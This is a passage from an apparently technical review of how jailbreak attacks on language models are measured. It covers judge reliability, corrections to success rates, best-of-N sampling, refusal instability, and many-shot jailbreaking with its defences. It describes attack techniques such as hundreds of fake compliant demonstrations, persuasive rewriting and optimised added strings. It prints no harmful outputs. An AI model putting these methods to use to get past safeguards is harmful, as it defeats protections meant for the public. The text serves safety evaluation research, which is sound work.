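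Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using all 313 prompts. Most scored far below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. On GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5, and the strongest used another language model to rewrite the request. The models were still vulnerable, because an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each prompt would have averaged at least 0.95 on every model.

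The scores may have been low because the jailbreaks made the models less able to answer. Scores from safety-trained models could not test this, because a low score could reflect either unwillingness or inability. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to separate these causes. First, they gave Dolphin the same forbidden prompts under each jailbreak. Dolphin is willing to answer such prompts without a jailbreak, so differences in its scores should reflect ability. Second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, and gave these to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse.

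In both experiments, the jailbreaks that produced the most non-refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers. But Souly and colleagues measured non-refusal by phrase matching, which counts garbled text as willingness to answer. A jailbreak that mostly confuses models would therefore rank high on non-refusal and low on ability, creating part of the pattern without making any model more willing to answer. The drop in answer quality does not depend on phrase matching, and later researchers have measured it as a "jailbreak tax".

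### Dividing the request and cleaning the reply

The StrongREJECT judge still forms one impression of how specific a reply is. A long request may have an essential part that the reply omits while describing the rest in detail. Chu and colleagues designed JADES to expose such omissions. It takes the request and the reply, and works in four steps:

1. A language model divides the request into at most five sub-questions and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
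2. Another step removes sentences that have nothing to do with the request.
3. For each sub-question, a model selects the remaining sentences that address it, without rewording them.
4. A judge scores each selection 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

The final score is the weighted sum of the individual scores. A final score of 0.25 or less counts as failure, and 0.75 or more counts as success. Anything in between is a partial success, a category that yes-or-no rules lack.

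Chu and colleagues show the full scoring calculation for one fluent but empty reply. The reply listed harmless materials that would not work, described the assembly vaguely and left out the final stage.

| Part of the request | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Assembly | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1125 |
| Final stage | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.1125 |

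The reply fails. Ten of its sentences were about materials, but the number of sentences did not add to its score. A reader who disagrees with the result can identify which weight or score led to it, which would not be possible with a single verdict.

The method depends on dividing the request into sensible sub-questions. Two people checked 100 divisions and accepted 98, along with the weights in 96 of those. One rejected case was a request to explain why a false claim about an election was true. The model had included a sub-question on whether the reply acknowledged that the claim was false, so a reply would have gained marks for doing the opposite of what the user wanted.

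*GuidedBench* (2025) replaces the automatic division with prepared guidelines that list the points a successful answer to each request must contain. The score is the share of these points present in the response, with all points weighted equally. The judge has less to decide, but someone must write guidelines for every new request.

Jailbreaks cause a further problem because they fill replies with material of their own, such as role-play dialogue or program code. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, call this jailbreak noise and argue that it distorts the StrongREJECT ratings. Their system takes the request and the reply, splits the reply into small units of meaning and extracts those that bear on the request. Two further models rate the extract for relevance (*s*₁) and conciseness (*s*₂), each from 0 to 1. Its quality is

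*s*₁ − β(1 − *s*₂),

where β sets the penalty for leftover padding. The system revises the extract until the quality stops improving or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Only then does a judge read the extract and output yes or no. A yes requires that the answer match the intent of the request and be complete, so the vague reply should fail. A complete answer that is false could still pass, since the criterion includes no check of facts.

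### Convincing answers that are false

In a second example, the model again replies in confident numbered steps but names exact materials and quantities, all of them wrong. A StrongREJECT judge that missed the errors could rate the reply 5 for both specificity and convincingness, which gives a score of 1. Under the rubric, the judge must comment on errors in the reply, but it has no correct answer or search tool to check against, and it must prefer the higher rating when unsure. The people who graded the validation set, by contrast, could look up the facts.

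For some requests, "convincing" is still the right criterion. A fraudulent message needs to persuade its reader, whether or not it is true. But if an attacker asks for instructions, a response that is convincing but false fails to give them what they wanted.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, deal with false instructions by giving the judge a reference answer. The input is the request, the reply and the reference, which contains keywords for the topic and the key information that a full answer would include. A language model generates the reference beforehand. The judge then works through four checks and puts the reply in one of five classes:

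- Rejective: the model refuses.
- Irrelevant: the reply is about something else.
- Unhelpful: the reply is on topic but too vague or fragmentary to use.
- Incorrect: the reply attempts real guidance, but it is wrong or unworkable.
- Successful: none of the above applies.

The vague reply is unhelpful and the confident false one is incorrect. Most other scoring rules either treat these two failures as the same or don't detect them. Liu and colleagues also ran the judge without the reference on five attacks and four models, and the measured success rate was higher in all 20 combinations. In one combination, it was 33.0% without the reference and 14.0% with it, while human graders put it at 15.5%.

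GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote these references, and an error in one could make a correct reply look wrong. A reply that describes a different but workable method could also score too low. Good references for forbidden prompts are themselves harmful answers, so researchers cannot safely publish them.

Chu and colleagues added an optional extension to JADES that splits the reply into single factual claims, checks each one and passes the results to the judge. On 200 replies to 50 questions with reference answers from Wikipedia, the extended version was 97% accurate, an improvement of more than 10% over JADES without the extension.

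In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) assembled a harder test from 154 replies in which models gave a deliberately false answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. Such a reply protects the public much as a refusal would, but it looks like compliance. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of the replies as successful jailbreaks, and JADES counted 79.2%. With the fact-checking extension, JADES counted 81.8%, so the benefit that Chu and colleagues had found did not carry over to these replies.

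Wu and colleagues' own system, SEAV, splits a reply into steps, searches the web for evidence on each, checks whether the steps are in a workable order and scores how well someone could act on the whole reply. It still counted 42.2% of the false replies as successes. With a different judge model and search service, the figure was 18.2%, which suggests that the choice of judge matters as much as the procedure. Nobody checked each of the 154 supposedly false replies for errors, so some may have been accurate, and the true false positive rates may be lower.

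The order of steps also matters, because a procedure can fail even when every sentence in it is true. Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps of 137 everyday how-to procedures so that at least one step came before something it depended on. Of the procedures each judge had first counted as successes, this changed StrongREJECT's verdict on 1.5% and SEAV's on 61.0%. SEAV's verdict also changed in 9.6% of cases when the new order was still workable.

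However, a fact check can pass an instruction that is too vague to follow, such as "Choose suitable materials," because it is true. Wu and colleagues found that such instructions could pass SEAV's checks in a small sample of the everyday procedures, and they proposed a separate check for detail.

It is less clear how much false answers inflate ordinary jailbreak results. Liu and colleagues found that "unhelpful" was the most common failure and "incorrect" was generally rare, though their references may have missed errors. Wu and colleagues classified 94.7% of a sample of 322 requests as seeking instructions, for which correctness matters, but they had first selected replies with several ordered steps. Vague answers may well cause more error in results on older models, while deliberately false answers are a growing concern if newer models often give them.

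### The baseline for usefulness

A usefulness score also needs a standard of comparison, such as the best answer the same model would give without safety training. Huang and colleagues argue for this standard. They reason that a model without safety training would answer a malicious question as fully as any other, so a jailbreak succeeds when it restores that behaviour.

The same jailbreak score can mean different things depending on what the model would score without safety training. Suppose two models each score 0.4 under a jailbreak, but without safety training the first would score 0.4 and the second 0.9. The jailbreak has recovered everything the first model could offer, but less than half of what the second could. StrongREJECT gives both models 0.4 because the top of its scale is fixed. In the fine-tuned version of its judge, the highest grade means "the maximum amount of assistance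 a competent model could give", whichever model the tester is studying.

This baseline is hard to obtain for commercial models because outsiders don't have access to a version without safety training. Dolphin, which was built from a different model, was used as a substitute. The baseline also doesn't measure how much an answer adds to what people can already find, since a model's best possible answer might be the same as the first result of a web search.

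The alternative is to compare the response with what a person could find without the model. Mazeika and colleagues call what the response adds "differential harm". For each test set, one of them spent ten minutes with a search engine trying to satisfy 20 randomly chosen requests. The searches satisfied 55% of the requests from one earlier set and 50% of those from AdvBench, but none of HarmBench's contextual requests, which come with specific background material for the model to work on. Attack success rates were considerably higher on the contextual requests, so the models complied more often with the requests for which a search engine was least useful. One person's brief searches are a rough measure, and a more skilled searcher or a longer search would have raised the percentages.

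By this standard, even a perfect StrongREJECT score shows little added danger, because Souly and colleagues chose prompts that a non-expert could answer with Google in under an hour. They chose these so that other researchers could publish the replies safely. A high score on those prompts is evidence that the model will answer well when it should refuse, but it doesn't show whether the model would do as well on requests that a search engine can't answer. That depends on the model's knowledge and skill.

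The model's own unrestricted answer is the more relevant baseline for judging whether a context overrides refusal, while estimating real-world risk requires a comparison with a search engine. Defenders of the first baseline can argue that what a search engine returns has no bearing on whether safety training worked. Mazeika and colleagues partly accept this, and kept many searchable requests in HarmBench because developers may want their models to refuse those too.

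Some requests need neither baseline because a developer wants them refused even if the answer would be wrong or easy to find. Wu and colleagues give the examples of sexual material involving children, routes to biological or chemical weapons of mass destruction, and threats against identifiable people. They recommend counting every non-refusal of such requests as a safety failure, whatever its quality.

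## How reliable the judges and the reported success rates are

People who design a judge usually also test it, often on replies they collected themselves. Running several judges on the same replies and checking their verdicts against human labels gives a fairer comparison.

### Six judges on the same replies

In September 2026, Mu, an independent researcher, tested the HarmBench, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar, StrongREJECT, JADES and JailMeter judges on two sets of replies. The first set has 400 replies from four older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, under five attacks. Three people had labelled each reply as failed, partially successful or successful, and the study counted partial successes as successes. The second set has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, and 73 of them are successes. Its creators had left out explicit refusals, which are easy to judge, so it contains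 harder cases.

Five of the six judges are procedures that can run on any general language model. Mu ran all five on the same model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen altered so that it would not refuse to assess harmful text. Differences between their scores should therefore come from the procedures. The sixth judge, HarmBench, used its own classifier.

Precision is the share of a judge's "successes" that people also called successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge finds. F1 is a kind of average of the two, and it is low if either is low.

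| Judge | F1, 400 replies | F1, 330 replies | Accuracy, 330 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.5% | 89.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.8% | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 81.2% | 69.6% | 85.5% |

JADES came first on both sets, with an accuracy of 92.3% on the 400 replies, and HarmBench came third. JADES also had the lowest false positive rates, 5.8% and 3.9%. On the harder set, accuracy makes the judges look better than they are, because a judge that always answered "failed" would be right 77.9% of the time. JailbreakBench's precision on that set was 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were actually failures.

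The ranking comes from one person's study of English replies. JADES beat StrongREJECT by 11 replies on the first set and 7 on the second. The first set comes from the JADES paper and the second from the JailMeter paper, so each may reflect its makers' idea of what counts as a success. That doesn't explain JADES's result, since it also won on JailMeter's set. JailMeter finished below the top three on its own set.

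### The same replies with another judge model

When Huang and colleagues introduced JailMeter, they tested it on the same 330 replies with GPT-4o mini as the judge model and measured 97.3% accuracy. In the same test, StrongREJECT detected only 25.7% of the real successes, and its F1 was 37.5%, compared with 85.0% in Mu's study. JailbreakRadar classified so many replies as successful that its accuracy was 29.1%. The judge model is the most obvious difference between the two studies, but they may also have used different cut-offs for the StrongREJECT score.

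A change of judge model can't explain every disagreement. HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier comes with its own model, yet its ranking still varies between studies. Huang and colleagues measured an F1 of 65.6% for that classifier and 69.6% for JailbreakBench on the same data, but Mu ranked the classifier higher. Some other detail must matter, perhaps how each study formatted the replies or where it cut them off. A published accuracy figure therefore describes a judge in one set-up, and researchers who use the judge in a different one need to check it again.

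### From judge error to a wrong success rate

The percentages for JailbreakBench on the harder set fit the following counts.

| Human label | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| Failure | 30 | 227 | 257 |

Recall is 55/73, or about 75%, and the false positive rate is 30/257, or about 12%. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these two numbers determine what a tester will report. If *s* is the true success rate, *t* the judge's recall and *f* its false positive rate, then on average

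reported ASR = *t* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed, a rate of 2%. The judge labels about 15 of them as successes, along with about 114 of the 980 failures. The tester therefore reports a success rate of about 13%, even though nearly nine in ten of the reported successes are failures.

With these values, the judge overstates true success rates below about 32% and understates higher ones, so a true rate of 80% would appear as 63%. It also shrinks the differences between attacks, so a real difference of 10 percentage points appears as 6.4.

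The 12% comes from a set without refusals, but most replies in an ordinary test of a well-trained model are refusals. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 replies are plain refusals that the judge never mistakes for successes, and the 20 real successes are among the other 100. The judge then reports 15 real successes and about 9 false ones, a reported success rate of 2.4%. The true rate is 2% in both examples, so the size of the distortion depends on how the failed attempts fail. The judge has more chances to be wrong when a context produces rambling or off-topic text than when the model simply refuses.

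### Correcting the rate

Solving the same equation for the true rate gives a correction:

*s* = (reported ASR − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

With the JailbreakBench figures, the correction turns 13% back into 2%. It works only if *t* and *f* are the judge's error rates on the replies being scored, and the example with 900 refusals shows how easily these rates can differ between sets of replies. Applying the 12% to a reported rate of 2.4% would give a negative result.

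The correction also magnifies uncertainty. The false positive rate was estimated from 30 errors in 257 replies, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 16%. At the low end, a reported success rate of 13% corrects to about 7%, and at the high end it corrects to below zero. If recall is close to the false positive rate, the denominator is close to zero and the formula is useless, because the judge's labels barely distinguish success from failure. Correcting low success rates, which matter most for a well-defended model, therefore requires a large hand-labelled sample from the same test.

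One pair of error rates for a whole study is often not enough, because a judge's error rates can differ between target models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Its recall is 76% and its false positive rate 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The reported success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which wrongly makes the second system look less safe. They also cite a real case in which judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend publishing the judge's performance separately for each target model and each kind of attack, which few jailbreak studies do.

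### Judges under attack conditions

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the largest set of human labels on this question. It tested four open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on 100 HarmBench requests, using five methods, including plain asking, and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. It then selected 2,746 of them so that each combination of model and method had equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Four automatic judges, including HarmBench's classifier and LlamaGuard-3, were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

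This near-chance accuracy is far worse than the accuracy in Mu's comparison, at least partly because of which replies were labelled. The team labelled only replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already scored as harmful, because labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. Accuracy on all replies would be higher. The labellers also counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the content was correct, a looser standard than the complete answer that JailMeter's makers required.

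The labels are still strong evidence that false positives are common among reported successes. By the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, which is 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently having swapped two percentages.)

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed. Precision also falls when real successes are rare, so a value from one test can be wrong for another. JailbreakBench's precision was 64.7% on a set where 22% of replies were successes. Multiplying the reported 13% by that precision gives about 8%, but the true rate was 2%. The paper avoids this error to the extent that it takes precision from the same models and attacks whose success rates it corrects.

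### The semantic reconstruction game

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, October 2026) proposes a judge in which a language model sees only the reply and reconstructs the request it answers, ignoring anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. If nothing else is left in the reply, the attempt counts as a failure. Otherwise, the judge generates five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The model then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy in turn and chooses the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither. The attempt counts as a success if the model chooses the reconstructed request in most of the five comparisons.

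For instance, if someone asks how to bake bread and the reply explains how to store it, the reconstructed request is about storing bread. It shares a topic with the original request but doesn't match it, so the reply fails.

Davis and colleagues ran four attacks on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with 50 attempts for each combination of attack and judge model. They compared the game with a judge that answers one yes-or-no question: does the reply comply? The table gives the success rates from both methods with three judge models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

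| Attack | Yes/no: Qwen | Yes/no: Ministral | Yes/no: Gemma | Game: Qwen | Game: Ministral | Game: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 8% | 68% | 84% | 86% | 64% | 82% |
| One persuasive rewriting | 0% | 2% | 64% | 34% | 18% | 34% |
| Optimised added string | 6% | 10% | 88% | 48% | 36% | 42% |
| Optimised string in chosen positions | 4% | 12% | 78% | 70% | 42% | 56% |

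They conclude that a success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. The yes-or-no columns support this. Changing the judge model moves the rate for a given attack by 64 to 82 points, while changing the attack moves it by only 24 when Gemma is the judge. With the game, changing the judge model moves the rate by 12 to 28 points and changing the attack moves it by 46 to 52, so the attack matters more. The conclusion therefore holds when small models are asked a crude question, but a better procedure can reverse it.

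The judge model also gave feedback to the attack while it ran, and each column comes from a separate run with its own replies. Some of the spread may therefore reflect stronger or weaker attacks rather than different verdicts on the same text. Chance does not plausibly explain the largest gap, between 3 and 44 successes out of 50.

Davis and colleagues designed the game to avoid false positives, even if that meant missing real successes, and it made almost no errors on refusals. With Qwen as the judge model, it labelled 305 of the 1,361 human-graded StrongREJECT replies as successes, close to the 291 that people had found, but only 191 of its labels were correct. The totals were close because its 114 false positives roughly offset the 100 successes it missed. The StrongREJECT rubric with the same judge model made only 13 false positives but missed 240 successes. On human-labelled HarmBench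 replies, the game's F1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.79 depending on the judge model, while simple phrase matching scored 0.74.

In a test with replies sorted by type, about 40% of the substantive answers didn't contain enough information for the judge models to reconstruct the user's request. A game that relies on this reconstruction will therefore tend to miss successful jailbreaks when many different requests could have led to the same answer.

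### One attempt, many attempts or many variants

Even with a perfect judge, two papers can use "attack success rate" for different quantities. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, distinguish three:

- Average ASR is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- Success in any of *N* attempts counts a forbidden prompt as broken if at least one of *N* tries works.
- Success by any of several variants counts a prompt as broken if at least one version of the attack works.

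Average ASR measures how often a single attempt succeeds. The other two measures describe a persistent attacker who can recognise a good answer, and they can only rise as the number of tries grows. How fast they rise depends on how successes are spread over the prompts. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Three models with the same average ASR can therefore have very different rates of at least one success over 50 attempts.

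| How successes are spread | Average ASR | Any of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |
| One prompt in ten succeeds 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 10% |
| One prompt in fifty always succeeds, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

Readers can't calculate the right-hand column from the average alone, so they can't convert one figure into the other when two papers report different ones. The same applies to variants. If ten variants each break 10% of the prompts, together they break 10% if they all work on the same prompts, and 100% if no two work on the same prompt.

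Real models differ in this respect. Luo and Han sent 100 forbidden prompts to several models without any attack, and counted a prompt as broken if any reply within the query limit was judged harmful.

| Model | 5 queries | 15 queries | 36 queries | 80 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

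The jailbreak success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% after five queries to 27% after 80. It would have reached about 94% if every prompt had the same chance of success on each query, so most of the prompts almost never succeed and a minority succeed often. On Vicuna, an older model with weak refusals, repetition alone was enough for nearly every prompt to succeed.

An attack tested with many queries needs a control that gets the same number. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper by Yangsibo Huang and others (not the JailMeter team) that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one on Llama 2 13B chat. The new method's result used the best of 392 replies per prompt, while the older method's used a single reply. With 392 tries, even a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success.

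They also sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of the 160 forbidden prompts published with JailbreakRadar, using no attack and setting the output randomness high. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the JailbreakRadar study had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of tries, though with a slightly different judge. The published control scored 31%, but it used only one reply per prompt, which makes the jailbreaks look much more powerful than they were. Some of that 31% was not a safety failure, since several of the "forbidden" prompts asked for ordinary information that no provider's policy prohibits.

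Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never complies, but the judge has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, about 40% of prompts will show at least one "success" within 50 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that one attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefits disproportionately from such errors. The paper recommends requiring several positive verdicts per prompt, which would remove many of the isolated mistakes. It would also discard some rare but real successes, which matters if a single useful answer is enough to do harm.

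### Refusals that vary between runs

Most benchmarks send each prompt once. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 forbidden prompts, without any jailbreak, 20 times each to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The runs used five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts had replies with different labels across the 20 runs.

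Some of these changes are only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. When he counted it as compliance, the share fell to 17.8%. The changes were concentrated in certain topics. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

Part of the variation came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 produced exactly the same text in all five runs at temperature zero for 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of them. Llama 3.1 produced identical text for 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels for only 1.

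For Llama 3.1, a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Using three runs drawn from all temperatures raised this agreement to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. When compared only with the majority of the five runs at the same temperature, a single run matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

Random variation of this kind need not bias an average success rate, because chance refusals and chance answers tend to cancel out over many prompts. It is a bigger problem for claims about individual prompts. If a test set keeps only the prompts that a model refused in a single trial, a prompt that the model answers 20% of the time still has an 80% chance of being included. Researchers therefore have to rerun the control without a context after filtering, as many times as they run the test with the context. Larsen didn't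 test jailbreak-style contexts or bigger models, so we can't tell from his data how large the problem is for either.

### How many prompts are enough

A success rate from a limited number of prompts is an estimate, even if the judge is perfect and the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. The table gives 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which remain usable when successes are rare. The calculation assumes one reply per prompt and prompts sampled independently and at random from the requests that matter.

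| Prompts | Observed 2% | Observed 10% | Observed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4–10.5% | 4.3–21.4% | 36.6–63.4% |
| 100 | 0.6–7.0% | 5.5–17.4% | 40.4–59.6% |
| 300 | 0.9–4.3% | 7.1–13.9% | 44.4–55.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.3–3.1% | 8.3–12.0% | 46.9–53.1% |

JailbreakBench has 100 prompts. With samples of that size, success rates of 40% and 50% from two separate samples could differ by chance alone. Comparing both conditions prompt by prompt on the same set can detect smaller effects. If none of 50 attempts succeed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%.

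Real test sets contain less information than their size suggests if many prompts are nearly identical. Collecting 50 replies to each of 100 prompts provides a lot of information about those requests but little about others, so it isn't equivalent to testing 5,000 prompts. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. With 10,000 replies, the 13% in the JailbreakBench example would have a margin of error below one percentage point, but the true rate would still be 2%.

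## Experiments with example dialogues and framing text before the question

Demonstrations suit controlled experiments because a researcher can add them one at a time and record how refusals change. The first experiments, in 2023 and early 2024, used only a few demonstrations.

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023, a different team from the one behind *Jailbroken*) put sample exchanges before requests from AdvBench. When the sample assistant complied with forbidden prompts, the attack success rate on GPT-4 was 81%. Examples in which it refused worked as a defence, and one or two were usually enough. On Llama 2, they cut the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string to the prompt from 21% to zero.

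The team also used a mixture of patterns, much like the one in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, to explain why refusing examples should be more efficient. The number of complying examples needed again grows with ln 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the complying pattern in the model. For refusing examples, that term becomes ln 1/(1 − λ), which is almost zero in a safety-trained model. With the values used to illustrate the theorem, 25 complying examples are enough, compared with 5 refusing ones.

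Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks* that demonstrations overcame refusal in Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B but not in Llama 2 7B. The Vicuna result is weak evidence that demonstrations have an effect, because Luo and Han later got harmful answers to most of their prompts from a Vicuna model just by repeating the prompts.

### From a few demonstrations to hundreds

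The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million in about a year. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the extra room to test hundreds of demonstrations. Each prompt contained an invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, followed by the real request. The main experiments varied only the number of demonstrations.

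The experiments included three kinds of test. The first used forbidden prompts on topics such as weapons and disinformation. The second used yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy. The third used harmless questions, and the unwanted behaviour was insulting the user.

The team used a classifier to count how often the model complied, and also calculated −log *p* for particular harmful answers. The second measure can detect a change while harmful answers are still too rare to appear in a sample.

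Five example dialogues had no effect on Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, but 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful answers to the forbidden prompts was still rising at the longest length tested, nearly 70,000 tokens. A separate part of the team repeated the experiment on HarmBench with its own code, and the example dialogues succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other attack in the benchmark.

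The evidence that demonstrations can produce long harmful answers comes mainly from one model. Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, but they compared the models on the personality questions. About 128 demonstrations were enough for the models to give the unwanted answers, though Llama 2's short context window limited how many it could receive. Answering "yes" to a question about a psychopathic trait is much easier than writing a complete answer to a forbidden prompt.

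### What the slope and the intercept mean

The measurements followed a power law. For *n* demonstrations, the average of −log *p* was

−log *p* = *C* *n*^(−α) + *K*.

If *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

log(−log *p*) = log *C* − α log *n*.

The intercept, log *C*, is the height of the line at one demonstration. A higher intercept means a safer model, because the harmful answer starts out less probable. The slope, α, is how quickly additional demonstrations make that answer more probable. If *K* is above zero, the harmful answer never becomes certain, however many demonstrations the model sees.

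The difference between slope and intercept matters for defences. The table gives an invented example for a one-word answer with *K* = 0.

| Model | 1 demonstration | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*C* = 9, α = 0.5) | 0.01% | 11% | 32% | 57% | 75% |
| Higher intercept (*C* = 18, α = 0.5) | under 0.001% | 1% | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| Lower slope (*C* = 9, α = 0.25) | 0.01% | 1% | 4% | 11% | 20% |

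Doubling *C* makes the model look almost perfectly safe at one demonstration, but using four times as many demonstrations restores the original probability. In general, multiplying *C* by *k* multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by *k*^(1/α). Halving the slope has no effect at one demonstration but helps more as demonstrations are added, and with a slope of zero, adding demonstrations would have no effect.

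### Harmless tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on tasks unrelated to harm, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. They took this as some evidence that the demonstrations work through ordinary in-context learning. If so, a defence that removes the effect could damage a useful ability. However, the similar curves don't prove a shared mechanism, because different processes can produce power laws, including two simplified mechanisms that Anil and colleagues described.

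They also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. On many tasks, the larger models learned faster from the demonstrations, so they needed fewer to reach a given probability of harmful answers. HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within model families for the attacks it tested. Both results could hold if larger models are no easier to trick in general but learn faster from examples. In that case, greater capability would make example dialogues more dangerous.

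### Training against the demonstrations

Anil and colleagues tracked the slope and intercept during a model's ordinary safety training. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but did not lower the slope. More of the same training would therefore increase the number of demonstrations needed to jailbreak the model, but would not make it safe at every prompt length.

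They then trained models specifically against the attack. Supervised training used harmless responses to prompts containing up to ten harmful demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, penalised harmful responses to the same kind of prompt. In supervised tests with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept again rose and the slope hardly changed.

Training that raises the intercept may be enough for a product with a short context window, because the jailbreak can then need more demonstrations than fit. Anil and colleagues were doubtful about relying on it, since other kinds of jailbreak can lower the intercept again. They left open whether a different kind of training would change the slope.

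*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, whose two authors include a member of Anil's team, reported such a change the following year. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, some of them ordinary conversations and others containing many harmful demonstrations followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer. They also tested input sanitisation, which strips the reserved role markers from the user's text so that an embedded dialogue no longer looks like real turns.

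Fine-tuning flattened the slope on all four test sets, and on three of them adding demonstrations no longer made the harmful answer more probable. Two language models judged whether the responses were appropriate. The table gives the range of their judgments for two of the sets.

| Test | No demonstrations, original model | 48 demonstrations, original model | 48 demonstrations, fine-tuned model |
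|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden prompts | 92–95% appropriate | 54–56% | 98% |
| Insults | 98% appropriate | 3–4% | 97–100% |

The control column, without demonstrations, shows that the demonstrations caused nearly all the failures. The effect also depends heavily on the behaviour. With 48 demonstrations, the original model insulted the user almost every time but still responded appropriately to more than half of the forbidden prompts.

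With input sanitisation alone, at least 99% of responses were appropriate on the three sets of forbidden prompts, but only 27–46% were appropriate on insults. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* suggests that an 8-billion-parameter model may simply have trouble following a dialogue without genuine role markers. If so, a larger model would benefit less from sanitisation. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, changing the speaker labels shifted the intercept but barely affected the slope.

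After fine-tuning, the model refused fewer harmless requests and was just as good as before at learning an artificial number task from examples. In long ordinary conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's responses by more than two to one.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* attributes the flatter slope to its varied training data, which included dialogues without the standard markers. The number of demonstrations used in training could also explain it. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, while the later study trained on up to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers and tested on 48. Its training may therefore have taught the model to resist prompts of the trained length but not longer ones. The study set Llama's context window to 8,192 tokens, which was too short to test longer prompts. It projects that the fine-tuned model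 might begin to fail at about 256 demonstrations, which would take up four times the length of that window.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Anil and colleagues also tested two defences that add text without changing the model. They used attacks with 205 demonstrations and requests involving deception, which succeeded 61% of the time without either defence.

Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%. Wei, Wang and colleagues had reported a much stronger effect, but their refusals did not have to counteract 205 examples of compliance. Position may also matter, since the single safe example that worked in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* came after the harmful ones.

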